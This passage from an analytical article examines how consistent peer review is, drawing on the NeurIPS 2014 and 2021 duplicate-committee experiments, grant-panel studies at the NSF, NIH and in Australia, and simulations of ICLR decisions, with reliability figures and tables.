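The chairs' observations in 2014 are consistent with this. During the discussion period, they noticed differences in leniency shrinking and scores becoming more consistent. But when Lawrence tracked the duplicated papers over time, the correlation between committees seemed to fall as late reviews arrived, and discussion did not fully restore it to its level at the reviewing deadline. He regarded this analysis as unfinished. If it holds, reviewers came to agree more with their own committee without agreeing more with the other one, as expected if they were mostly compromising. Beygelzimer and colleagues also saw little change in the correlation between committees during discussion in 2021.

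The choice of reviewers may be part of the explanation, along with discussion. Area chairs finalised the list of reviewers for each of their papers, and some may have chosen people with similar tastes. They could also add reviewers after the first reviews came in. Fitting the model to the scores from before the discussion would help separate these possibilities. A reliability near 0.29 would suggest that reviewers converged during discussion, while one near 0.50 would suggest that the reviewers on a committee were alike from the start.

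In either case, some of the shared opinion in the model is specific to one committee. If the duplicated papers were typical, a correlation of 0.55 means that only about 0.94 of the 1.28 would be shared by a second committee. Leaving leniency aside, about 37% of the variance in a reviewer's final score reflects something that both committees saw in the paper, 13% reflects the committee and 50% reflects the individual reviewer. "Half subjective" is therefore a fair description of how much reviewers on the same committee still differ after discussing a paper. For an author who wonders what reviewers on another committee would have thought, the subjective share is closer to 63%, because it includes the differences between committees.

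Reviewers also marked whether a paper was likely to have a major impact, and the chairs later compared these answers with citations. The committees' average answers correlated at only 0.27. This may be partly because the scale had just two levels, but the result gives no sign that reviewers agree more easily on importance than on quality.

Price's shortcut therefore makes a conference look more consistent than it is, at least when it relies on final scores. Huang found a gap in the same direction for 2021. He estimated single-reviewer reliability at 0.376 by fitting his model to ICLR scores, but the disagreement between the NeurIPS committees that year implied a value between 0.13 and 0.28.

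## The NeurIPS 2021 experiment

By 2021, submissions to the conference had grown more than fivefold, to 9,122. That year's program chairs, Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, repeated the 2014 experiment to see whether decisions had become less consistent as the conference grew. They again duplicated a tenth of the submissions, about 900 papers this time, which cut the margin of error by more than half.

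### A separate split for each paper

*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, describes how the chairs divided reviewers separately for each duplicated paper, whereas the 2014 experiment split all the reviewers into two halves. The chairs assigned each duplicated paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, created a copy of the paper, and randomly divided these people between the original and the copy. A different senior area chair oversaw each version. Any reviewer whom an area chair later invited for one version automatically had a conflict of interest with the other.

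If one half of the 2014 reviewers had been stricter than the other, it would have been stricter towards every duplicated paper, and this would have affected the disagreement rate. The two halves actually accepted similar numbers of papers, 43 and 44. The 2021 experiment split reviewers separately for each paper, so differences in strictness varied from one paper to the next. The 2021 committees also didn't know about the experiment, so area chairs could not favour the duplicated papers.

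Authors whose papers had been duplicated would receive two sets of reviews, so the chairs told them about the experiment just before releasing the initial reviews. The chairs asked them to answer each set independently and keep the experiment confidential. At that point 8,765 submissions were still under review, including 882 duplicated papers. All the results concern these 882.

As in 2014, a paper was accepted if either committee approved it, though now only if nobody found a fatal flaw. Under this rule, the conference accepted 92 papers that it would have rejected after a single review.

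### What the committees decided

| | Copy accepted | Copy rejected | Withdrawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original accepted** | 99 | 107 | – | 206 |
| **Original rejected** | 96 | 462 | – | 558 |
| **Withdrawn** | – | – | 118 | 118 |
| **Total** | 195 | 569 | 118 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected by chance at the average acceptance rate of 22.7%. The flip rate was 50.6%, compared with 77% expected by chance, and a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. Huang calculates 95% confidence intervals of 20% to 26% for the disagreement rate and 45% to 57% for the flip rate. The corresponding interval for the 2014 flip rate was about 36% to 62%.

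The correlation between the committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during the authors' replies and the discussion. The discussion may have improved the decisions in ways the scores don't reflect, but the outcome still depended about as much on who the reviewers were.

Some of the 203 splits were narrow. Area chairs had marked whether each decision was firm or could move up or down a level. The disagreement rate falls to 16% if agreement includes rejections paired with acceptances that "can be bumped down" and ordinary acceptances paired with rejections that "can be bumped up". In roughly three out of ten splits, then, at least one area chair had already said that the decision might reasonably go the other way. The 16% is not comparable with the baseline of 35.1%, because counting near misses as agreement would also raise the agreement expected by chance.

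### Moving the cutoff

NeurIPS presents most of its accepted papers as posters and chooses a few for spotlights or oral presentations, which carry more prestige. One committee picked 25 papers for spotlights and the other picked 23. Each committee rejected 13 of the other's picks, or 54% overall, so a spotlight paper was about as likely to be rejected by the other committee as any other accepted paper.

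If the conference had accepted only orals and spotlights, the committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers, with 3 in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues put the flip rate at this cutoff at 88.8%, compared with 97% for random selection. The disagreement rate would have been 5.4%, only 8% below its chance baseline. (The chairs' first report gave the gain as 3%.)

Three shared papers are too few to show how much worse than usual the agreement was. Committees choosing at random would have shared about one paper. If each committee had taken its highest-scoring papers, they would have shared about seven, given the correlation of 0.586 between their scores. Three is low for selection by score, but not low enough to rule it out. If the shortfall is real, area chairs may have chosen spotlights for something other than the score, such as likely impact, on which the 2014 committees had agreed even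 less than on quality.

The program chairs also used the area chairs' marks to test smaller changes. When they counted acceptances marked "can be bumped down" as rejections, the committees disagreed 25% less often than chance, compared with 35% less often for the actual decisions. At any acceptance rate below 22.7%, disagreeing 25% less often than chance means a flip rate of at least 58%. When they counted rejections marked "can be bumped up" as acceptances, the committees still disagreed 35% less often than chance. The program chairs concluded that making the conference much more selective would make its choices more arbitrary, but that accepting more papers might not make them appreciably less arbitrary.

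The marks are slightly unreliable, because area chairs sometimes changed a decision without updating the mark. For example, nine duplicated papers ended up as rejections marked "can be bumped down", which makes no sense. These errors matter less for the comparison of orals and spotlights, which doesn't use the marks.

### Ethics flags

Reviewers could also flag papers for ethics review, and the two committees agreed much less on these flags than on acceptance. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that 23 of the original papers and 22 of the copies were flagged, but only 3 papers had flags on both. When one committee flagged a paper, the other did not flag it 87% of the time. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but whether a paper got an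 ethics review still depended mostly on who had read it. The kappa is about 0.11, compared with 0.34 for acceptance.

Reviewers flagged 265 papers across the whole conference, and 97% of these were flagged by only one reviewer. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that no reviewer had flagged, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

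The conference sent each flagged paper to two ethics reviewers. For 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer saw no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other did. The two therefore disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. Random answers would have led to disagreement on half, so kappa is about 0.49. Experts asked directly whether a paper has an ethical problem seem to agree more than reviewers who must notice it unprompted. The comparison is rough, since the two ethics reviewers joined the same discussion and may have influenced each other.

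### How the chairs explained the splits

After the decisions came out, the program chairs contacted area chairs and senior area chairs about the papers on which the two committees had disagreed. They showed them the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the disagreement. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers, but heard from both committees on only 18.

In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement between the committees. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The written comments described borderline cases in which one committee had been slightly more generous. They also described real disagreements about the value of a contribution or the seriousness of its limitations, and significant problems that only one committee had found, such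 as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

The 45% and 7% are hard to trust. If chairs from both committees had answered equally often and judged without bias, about as many should have preferred the other committee's decision as their own, but those who took a side favoured their own committee by more than six to one. The program chairs suggest that opinions are hard to change once formed, and that the people who answered may have been more diligent and made better decisions to begin with. So we can't tell from the survey how many splits were mistakes. The share of borderline papers may be more trustworthy, because a chair can call a paper borderline without admitting an error.

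In both 2014 and 2021, missed fatal errors accounted for few of the disagreements, at least among the errors that either committee noticed. In 2021 the conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what it considered a fatal flaw. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference accepted both papers on conditions that the committees set together. These six cases are 3% of the splits. The 2014 organisers had found none. Authors may be no better placed to settle the remaining disagreements. In a survey at the 2021 conference, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022, *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*) found that co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when ranking their joint papers.

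### What the reviews themselves contain

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to divide the public reviews of 298 duplicated papers into nearly 24,000 claims and match those that made the same point. For 34% of the claims, the other committee made the same point at some level of detail, and for 12% it made exactly the same point. The two committees together raised an average of 27 distinct issues per paper, and 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer.

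Area chairs could still make a committee's decisions stable by picking out the important issues, so Liu and colleagues examined which issues appeared in their written decisions. An issue raised by one reviewer appeared in the decision 6% of the time, compared with 27% for an issue raised by two reviewers and 57% for one raised by three or more. Area chairs were no more likely to repeat a criticism that the paper supported than one that it contradicted. Since most issues are noticed by only one reviewer in a committee, an issue may affect one committee's decision and be absent from the other's because a second reviewer on the first committee happened to notice it too.

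These findings depend on a language model's judgment of which claims match and which are correct. The model judged correctness partly from the final version of each paper, where authors may have added what a reviewer had said was missing. Some criticisms that were fair when made will therefore look wrong.

The 34% overlap was measured on papers about which committees disagreed unusually often, and it may be higher for papers that both committees rejected. At least one committee accepted 302 of the duplicated papers, and the conference later rejected four of these, leaving 298 public papers. For two-thirds of the 298, one of the two committees had voted to reject.

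The same caution applies to the scores in this set. The variance among reviewers of the same paper was 1.07 within a committee and 1.33 when Liu and colleagues pooled the two committees. Reviewers' scores were closer to those from their own committee than to those from the other, as they apparently were in 2014. But a set made up mostly of split decisions will show such a gap even if reviewers never influence one another, because it over-represents papers that one committee happened to score high and the other low. The public papers therefore can't be used to determine how much of the gap comes from discussion.

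### Authors who answered only one committee

The largest known flaw in the experiment is that some authors did not answer both sets of reviews independently, although the chairs had asked them to. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the version with the higher scores. For 50 of the papers, the authors left comments only on that version.

A neglected version is more likely to be rejected, so uneven replies could have caused some of the split decisions. They may also explain why committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the 7,883 papers outside the experiment. At the higher rate, the two sets of decisions would have included about 55 more acceptances.

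In the extreme case, all 55 would have gone to papers that the other committee accepted, and the number of splits would fall from 203 to 148, the disagreement rate to 17% and the flip rate to 32%. The real effect was probably much smaller. If uneven replies had strongly favoured one version of many papers, the correlation between the committees' scores should have dropped during the discussion, but it rose slightly. Still, the flip rate of 50.6% is more likely to be a little too high than too low.

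### The withdrawn papers

The table also contains 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the initial reviews. Neither committee accepted these papers, so the chairs counted each one as an agreement. Huang points out that withdrawn papers can therefore increase the total without ever adding to the number of disagreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

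| | 2014 | 2021, all papers | 2021, without withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
| Acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Disagreement by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Reduction relative to chance | 33% | 35% | 31% |
| Flip rate | 49.4% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Flip rate by chance | 74% | 77% | 74% |
| Rejected papers accepted on re-review | 17.5% | 14.9% | 18.0% |

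The 2021 results look a little better than those from 2014 on most measures when the withdrawn papers are included, but the two years are almost identical without them.

The two 2021 columns treat withdrawn papers differently, and neither matches the 2014 sample exactly. In 2014, only four of the 170 duplicated papers dropped out before a full decision, so that year's figures include nearly all of the clear rejections. Leaving out the 118 papers withdrawn in 2021 removes many such cases and gives a disagreement rate of 26.6%. Counting all 118 as agreements lowers the rate to 23.0%. Most of them probably would have been agreements, since the chairs say that authors were most likely to withdraw when both versions were heading for rejection. If a tenth would have produced a split, the rate for all 882 papers would be 24.4%. A 2021 rate comparable with 2014 therefore lies between 23.0% and 26.6%,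 a range that includes the 2014 figure of 25.9%.

The flip rate is less affected because it counts only accepted papers, none of which was withdrawn. It changed by about one percentage point in seven years.

### Did growth make reviewing noisier?

The chairs concluded that the results gave no evidence of a more or less noisy process at the larger scale. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that growth had no effect. With withdrawn papers excluded, the disagreement rate rose by 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to +8 points. For the flip rate, the interval extends roughly 14 points on either side of the observed change. The experiment therefore rules out a large drop in consistency but not a moderate one. Duplicating more papers in 2021 would have narrowed these intervals only slightly, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 2014 sample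 of 166 papers.

Individual reviewers could also have become less reliable without making the committees' decisions less consistent, if larger committees averaged out the extra noise. The estimated single-reviewer reliabilities for the two years, about 0.29 and 0.26, are too close to show such a decline. Even so, the stable flip rate is evidence about the whole review process, not the skill of its reviewers.

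Two conferences also cannot isolate the effect of size, because the field's topics and the reviewing procedure both changed between 2014 and 2021, and the two experiments treated area chairs and authors differently. Growth may have done harm that better procedures offset. Still, the comparison is evidence against the simple fear that a conference with five times as many papers must choose among them much more randomly. Huang's estimates for ICLR, which grew about 24-fold between 2017 and 2025, also show no robust trend.

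## Experiments that reviewed grant proposals a second time

NeurIPS could accept a duplicated paper if either committee approved it, because a conference can easily fit in a few extra papers. Funding extra grants is expensive, so most researchers who wanted grant proposals reviewed a second time have organised simulated reviews with no money at stake. Those simulations found anything from moderate agreement to none. One experiment with real funding panels found more agreement than either NeurIPS experiment did.

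### Is a grant half luck?

The best-known experiment, also one of the oldest, dates from the late 1970s. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon took 150 proposals on which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided, 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences sent each proposal to about four new experts, who rated it by mail.

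*Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) reports that the average ratings from the old and new reviewers correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, depending on the field. Cole, Cole and Simon then ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by each set of ratings. In 25% of cases, a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. They concluded in 1981 that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on "the luck of the reviewer draw". Science News covered the study under the headline *Luck Is 50% of the Peer Review Process*.

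Half of the proposals fell on each side of the funding line, so coin tosses would reverse 50% of the decisions. The reviewers reversed 25%, half the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0.5.

Harnad, a psychologist and journal editor, thought this way of putting it was misleading. His main statistical objection was that the reversals add no information to the correlations. The normal model supports this, since correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 and a cutoff in the middle give a disagreement rate of 27% to 30%, slightly more than the experimenters counted. Harnad added that the correlations themselves follow from how much individual reviewers differed within each group. The Spearman-Brown formula can test this too, using the single-reviewer reliabilities that Cicchetti lists for the same proposals.

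| Field | Single-reviewer reliability (NSF, new reviewers) | Predicted correlation between groups | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical dynamics | 0.25, 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Economics | 0.37, 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Solid-state physics | 0.32, 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The formula's predictions are close for the NSF proposals, but for NeurIPS in 2014 it predicted a correlation of 0.75 when the actual one was 0.55. The NSF reviewers had worked separately by mail, whereas the NeurIPS scores came from reviewers who had already discussed the papers. The good fit for the NSF is therefore further evidence that contact between reviewers explains at least part of the 2014 discrepancy.

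Harnad also objected to the sample. In 1975 the NSF had funded 36% to 41% of new proposals in these fields, and its programme directors never chose from a set in which exactly half would be funded. The experimenters had stated in their longer report that the NSF's overall rate was close to 50%, but Harnad noted that they gave no data for this. The flip rate depends on the share of proposals funded. If the average correlation of about 0.63 also held in the full pool, two groups that each funded 38% of proposals would have a flip rate of about 35%. At the 22.7% acceptance rate of NeurIPS in 2021, it would be 46%. The "quarter" from the NSF and the "half" from NeurIPS therefore reflect nearly the same amount of agreement.

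The correlation between two groups' average ratings is about 0.63, so roughly 63% of the variance in an average rating reflects something a second group would also see. For one reviewer's rating, the share is about a third, so "half luck" is not quite right for the scores either.

Finally, nobody made a second funding decision. Programme directors told interviewers that they relied heavily on reviewers' comments, and they tended to ask for more reviews when the first four conflicted. Average ratings explained 92% of the variation in funding decisions in chemical dynamics by one statistical method and 54% by another. In their longer report, the experimenters advised caution about the reversals. Their study is good evidence about the consistency of ratings, but it doesn't show whether a second programme director would have reduced the differences or increased them.

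A third group of experts reviewed copies of the proposals without the applicants' names. Single-reviewer reliability stayed about the same in economics (0.37) and solid-state physics (0.33), so agreement in those fields did not depend on reviewers knowing the applicants' reputations. In chemical dynamics, reliability was only 0.18.

### Four panels, one set of applications

The NSF experiment involved no meetings, but the NIH makes its decisions largely in meetings. NIH panels are confidential, so Pier, Raclaw and colleagues set up and filmed four panels of their own for *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017). They recruited 42 cancer researchers who had won NIH grants, and an experienced former NIH officer selected the applications and assigned the reviewers. Most participants who answered a survey afterwards said the meetings were very similar or identical to real ones.

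All 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding. Sixteen had succeeded on the first attempt, and for the other nine the researchers used the earlier version that the NIH had rejected. Not every panel received every application, but each panel assigned three reviewers to each application it received. As at the NIH, the panels discussed only the half with the best preliminary scores.

Before the meetings, the assigned reviewers hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.084 across the four panels, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The panels' average scores were similar, so one unusually harsh panel doesn't explain the disagreement. The panels also differed on which applications to discuss, with an alpha of 0.20. After the meetings, alpha was 0.67 among members of the same panel, but −0.05 between panels. One application received final scores of 20, 29 and 50 from three panels,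 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst), and the fourth panel never discussed it.

A second paper from the project, published in 2018, compared 43 reviewers' scores with their written critiques. Reviewers did not agree on the applications' strengths and weaknesses, or on how many weaknesses should lead to a given score. Molly Carnes, one of the researchers, said that each person converted weaknesses into scores consistently, but that different people did so differently (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). The NIH scale allows this variation because it attaches an adjective such as "exceptional" or "outstanding" to each number, and reviewers decide what the adjective requires.

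### Why discussion creates agreement only inside a panel

The films show how panel members come to agree on what a score means. In one panel, the three assigned reviewers gave an application an average preliminary score of 3. After the discussion, each announced a final score of 4. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score. Another member agreed, and all three reviewers changed their scores to 5. In a different panel, the same application also started with an average of 3, but nobody made such a remark, or at least none that changed the scores, and it finished at 3.

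The members of each panel ended up agreeing with one another, but the two panels settled on different scores. Members of one panel hear and respond to the same colleagues' arguments, which members of another panel don't hear.

Discussion can make the members of a panel agree with each other without making separate panels agree more. Suppose that differences between applications contribute a variance of 1 to the scores, and that each reviewer's individual opinion contributes 3. If three reviewers average their scores without talking, the variance from individual opinions shrinks to 1, and the averages of two such panels have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Now suppose that the members of each panel talk until they all give the same score. Agreement inside each panel is then perfect, but the correlation between panels is still 0.5 if the members settle on their original average, and it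 falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, if they all adopt the view of one persuasive member. The correlation rises above 0.5 only if discussion brings out considerations that would have persuaded the other panel as well.

Pier and colleagues' data suggest that discussion did not help panels agree with one another. They go further and conclude that panels agreed less after discussion, because alpha between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. But the first figure covers all 25 applications, and the second covers only those that panels discussed. For the discussed applications alone, a footnote gives an alpha of −0.01 before discussion, so the panels did not agree on these to begin with. The gap between the highest and lowest panel average did widen, from 0.7 to 1.3 points, on the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. However, each panel discussed only applications to which it had given good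 preliminary scores, which kept the initial gaps artificially small.

Some of the agreement inside panels also comes from a rule. The assigned reviewers announce their final scores first, and by NIH practice the other members stay within that range or declare that they are going outside it. The rule can't be the main explanation, however, because average alpha among the assigned reviewers alone rose from 0.09 to 0.55.

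An experiment in Finland gives better evidence on the effect of discussion because it used more applications and assigned reviewers to panels at random. According to Pier and colleagues, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) divided 30 reviewers into two panels that assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland's health research council. Discussion did not improve the panels' reliability, and at NeurIPS in 2021 it raised the correlation between committees by only 0.01.

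*NIH peer review* shows that the assigned reviewers on real NIH panels also differ considerably less after discussion than before. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. If a funder supports a fifth of its proposals, and as many move up as down, discussion replaces between a quarter and a third of the proposals that would otherwise have been funded. Without evidence that a second panel would make the same replacements, it is hard to count them as corrections.

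### Twenty-six reviewers per proposal

Three reviewers per panel give a rough estimate of how much reviewers differ. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used far more reviewers per proposal. In that study, 412 scientists each read three of 48 proposals for R01s, the NIH's standard research grant, from 12 areas of biomedical science. Each proposal had 21 to 30 reviewers, with an average of 26.

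All 48 proposals had eventually won funding, but reviewers saw half of them in an earlier version that the NIH had rejected. The reviews came from an experiment on race and gender bias, so the applicants' names were fictitious. The researchers told reviewers that a conference call would follow, but none did, so the scores reflect no discussion.

Forscher and colleagues estimated that the average overall score from three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.2, and that reaching 0.5, which they considered a reasonable minimum, would take 12 reviewers. Both estimates imply that a single reviewer's score has a reliability of about 0.08. For ratings of the research's significance, a reliability of 0.5 would take 17 reviewers if only the ranking of proposals mattered, and 21 if differences in reviewers' leniency counted as error.

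Reviewers agreed most about the investigator. For that criterion, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.35 for ranking proposals, or 0.29 when differences in reviewers' leniency were counted as error. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be counting earlier grants and publications, which is easier than judging whether an idea is important. They point out that this shortcut would be reliable but not necessarily valid, like the method of the imaginary committees that choose papers by counting references.

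The written reviews were no more consistent than the scores. Forscher and colleagues counted words in nine categories, such as praise, criticism and references to ability. Each reviewer tended to use these words in similar ways across proposals, but different reviewers of the same proposal used them at unrelated rates. Word counts are a crude measure, because two reviewers can make the same objection in different words.

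### Similar proposals make reviewers look worse

The NIH rejects most applications, but Pier's and Forscher's teams could only obtain applications that were eventually funded, so both studies suffer from range restriction.

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) responded to the 2018 paper from Pier's project, which had estimated single-reviewer reliability at exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Other writers had since cited that paper as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues analysed 2,076 NIH applications and 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, both sets covering the whole range of quality. The reliability of the average of three reviewers' scores was 0.61 and 0.64, respectively. For one reviewer, it was 0.34 and 0.37, about the same as for the NSF proposals in the 1970s.

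When Erosheva and colleagues kept only the applications with the best scores, the estimated reliability fell to zero and stayed there until they included about 70% of the pool. They also showed that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, standard methods can estimate reliability as exactly zero when it is actually higher.

To illustrate range restriction, suppose the quality of all proposals has a variance of 1 and each reviewer's score adds noise with a variance of 2. The reliability of one reviewer's score is then 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. Averaging three reviewers' scores reduces the noise variance to 0.67 and raises the reliability to 0.60. These values are close to the real ones for the NIH. If the same reviewers score only the top 18% of proposals, the share that Erosheva and colleagues use to describe Pier's sample, and quality and noise follow normal distributions, the reliability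 depends on how the 18% were chosen.

| Proposals reviewed | Variance of quality | One reviewer | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Top 18% by three earlier reviewers' scores | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Top 18% by true quality | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Top 18% by the scores being analysed | – | 0 (estimate) | 0 (estimate) |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. Reliability falls because the proposals differ less in quality, while the reviewers' noise stays the same.

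The last row corresponds to the method of Erosheva and colleagues, who ranked applications by average score, kept the best, and calculated reliability from the same scores. This forces the averages close together without reducing the disagreement about each application, so the estimate drops to zero much sooner than it otherwise would. The studies by Pier's and Forscher's teams are closer to the second row, because earlier reviewers had made the selection. That kind of range restriction would lower single-reviewer reliability from 0.33 to about 0.21, which is still above the 2018 paper's upper limit of 0.14 and well above Forscher's 0.08. Both samples also included rejected versions, so their range should have been somewhat wider than the top 18%.

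Erosheva and colleagues are therefore right that a reliability of zero among successful proposals does not make the whole system arbitrary. But range restriction probably does not explain all of the gap. The simulated reviews may have been noisier than real ones. Pier's reviewers knew no funding depended on their scores, and Forscher's believed they were reading altered versions of old proposals.

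Which figure matters more to a funder is also debatable. Erosheva and colleagues argue that only the full range gives a fair test, because the NIH tells reviewers to score each application against all the others that might plausibly come in. Reviewers might make finer distinctions among the best applications if asked to compare only those. But the NIH funds fewer than a fifth of its applications, so the decisions that matter are mostly between good ones. A reliability of 0.61 counts as "good" by a common rule of thumb, but at a funding rate of 18%, reliability near that level still gives a flip rate of about half.

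### Two real panels in Australia

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council ran an experiment more like the NeurIPS ones. Two panels independently considered the same 60 applications for early-career funding, and their members did not know which applications had a duplicate. Both panels funded the same 23% of the applications and turned down the same 60%. They disagreed on the other 17%.

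The panels funded 32% of the applications on average, and the flip rate was 26%, compared with 68% for random choices. The experimenters report a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.75, though the usual formula for kappa gives about 0.61 from the same percentages. Both values are well above the 0.34 for NeurIPS in 2021. With only 60 applications, the flip rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 43%, but even the top of that range is below the 51% at NeurIPS. The higher funding rate explains only part of the difference.

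The experimenters suggested that the type of application, the panels or the applicants might explain the result. The type of application seems a good candidate, because early-career schemes support people and Forscher's reviewers agreed most about the investigator. If the Australian panels relied heavily on publication records, they would have agreed more easily, whether or not those records predict good research. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it did not compare different types of grant.

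Few other studies have compared panels directly. Erosheva and colleagues list one by Hodgson (1997) and another by Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011). The second, *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, is a simulation based on the Australian council's scores. When the simulated panels were larger, fewer proposals depended for their success on which reviewers were drawn, a pattern Snell later found in Canada. Such simulations reuse the original panel members' scores, so they cannot show how a separately recruited panel would have judged the proposals.

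### Asking the same reviewer twice

Two reviewers may disagree because they have different opinions, or because one of them might have given a different score on another day. To separate these possibilities, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) asked some of the reviewers in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* to score the same material again two weeks later.

Their 605 experienced reviewers each read two short summaries, like those an assigned reviewer presents to an NIH panel, rather than full proposals. One summary described an outstanding proposal with no weaknesses, and the other, chosen at random, described risks in the scientific approach, the investigator or both.

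Reviewers noticed the planted weaknesses. On the NIH's scale from 1 (best) to 9, the average overall score worsened from 1.95 for the flawless proposal to 4.03 for the one with both risks. Reviewers also disagreed more about the flawed proposals. The most common overall score was given by 55% of reviewers for the flawless proposal, but by only 29% when both risks were present. Weaknesses also affected unrelated scores. All the flawed summaries described the research environment identically, but the average environment score worsened from 1.95 when only the approach was risky to 3.01 when the investigator was risky as well.

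Schmaling and Gallo also report intraclass correlations between reviewers, 0.61 for the flawless summary and 0.26 to 0.28 for the others, and consider them similar to those in earlier grant studies. They are not comparable to those results, because each is calculated from the six scores given to a single summary and so doesn't measure whether reviewers agree on which proposals are better. The 0.61 may not measure agreement at all. The published averages and standard deviations imply a value of only about 0.08 for agreement on how the six scores should differ, so the 0.61 more likely reflects generous reviewers giving higher scores on all six.

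Eighty-three reviewers each scored their two summaries again, this time choosing from the scale's adjectives without seeing the numbers. The correlation between the first and second overall scores was 0.61 for the flawless summary, 0.62 for the one with both risks, and 0.53 for the one with a risky investigator. It was zero for the one with a risky approach, though only 26 people rated that version twice.

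Since everyone was rating the same text, a correlation of 0.61 means that about 61% of the variation between reviewers was stable over two weeks. The other 39% came from reviewers scoring the text differently the second time. The change from numbers to adjectives may have added to that share, and reading a full proposal might produce steadier judgments than reading a summary. Still, some of the apparent disagreement between experts seems to be inconsistency within each of them. Averaging more scores would reduce this part of the disagreement, but choosing reviewers who think alike would not remove it.

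## Estimates from public conference reviews, 2017 to 2027

NeurIPS had papers reviewed by two committees only in 2014 and 2021. ICLR publishes its reviews, scores and decisions every year, including those for rejected papers. Only one committee reviews each ICLR paper, but researchers can use the scores to model the reviewers and simulate a second review of every paper.

### Simulating a second committee

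Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, used simulation to estimate how consistent ICLR's decisions were from 2017 to 2020. They treated each paper's average score as its true quality and simulated three new reviewers by adding random errors, drawn from the gaps between real scores and their papers' averages. They then accepted or rejected the paper using a formula fitted to area chairs' past decisions. In the simulation, the chance that a second committee would accept a paper the first had accepted fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the actual scores, fell from 0.56 to 0.39.

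The simulated chances are probably too high. An average of three scores is partly luck, so average scores vary more than true quality does. The estimated errors are also too small, because each reviewer's own score pulls the average towards it. If alpha is a fair estimate of single-reviewer reliability, the chance for 2020 is about 61% under the normal model.

Huang's model, published in October 2026, separates quality from luck. It works in four steps:

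1. Each paper has a hidden quality, and each reviewer forms an impression of it that contains a random error. The score depends on which of several boundaries the impression passes. The model estimates the boundaries separately for each year, because ICLR has used scales with ten, six and four levels.
2. The model compares how much scores vary among reviewers of the same paper with how much they vary between papers. This gives the single-reviewer reliability.
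3. A formula fitted to 28,476 papers with known decisions predicts from the average and spread of a paper's scores whether ICLR would accept it.
4. The simulation gives each paper two new sets of scores, turns each set into a decision and counts the disagreements. It repeats this 1,000 times.

The records contain 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025. The modelled committees have three reviewers per paper up to 2020 and four afterwards, as at ICLR itself, and they disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, depending on the year. The modelled flip rate is 26% to 40%, lower than the roughly 50% measured at NeurIPS, partly because ICLR is less selective. It accepted 31% to 43% of the papers that reached a decision.

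### Testing the model against NeurIPS

Huang tested the model against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, using ICLR scores from the same year and the NeurIPS acceptance rate. With four reviewers per paper, the modelled committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers. The real committees disagreed on 26.6% (confidence interval 24% to 30%), excluding withdrawn papers. With three reviewers, the modelled rate is 24.0%, which is consistent with the experiment, but most NeurIPS papers with public reviews had at least four. The model therefore seems to overestimate how consistent committees are.

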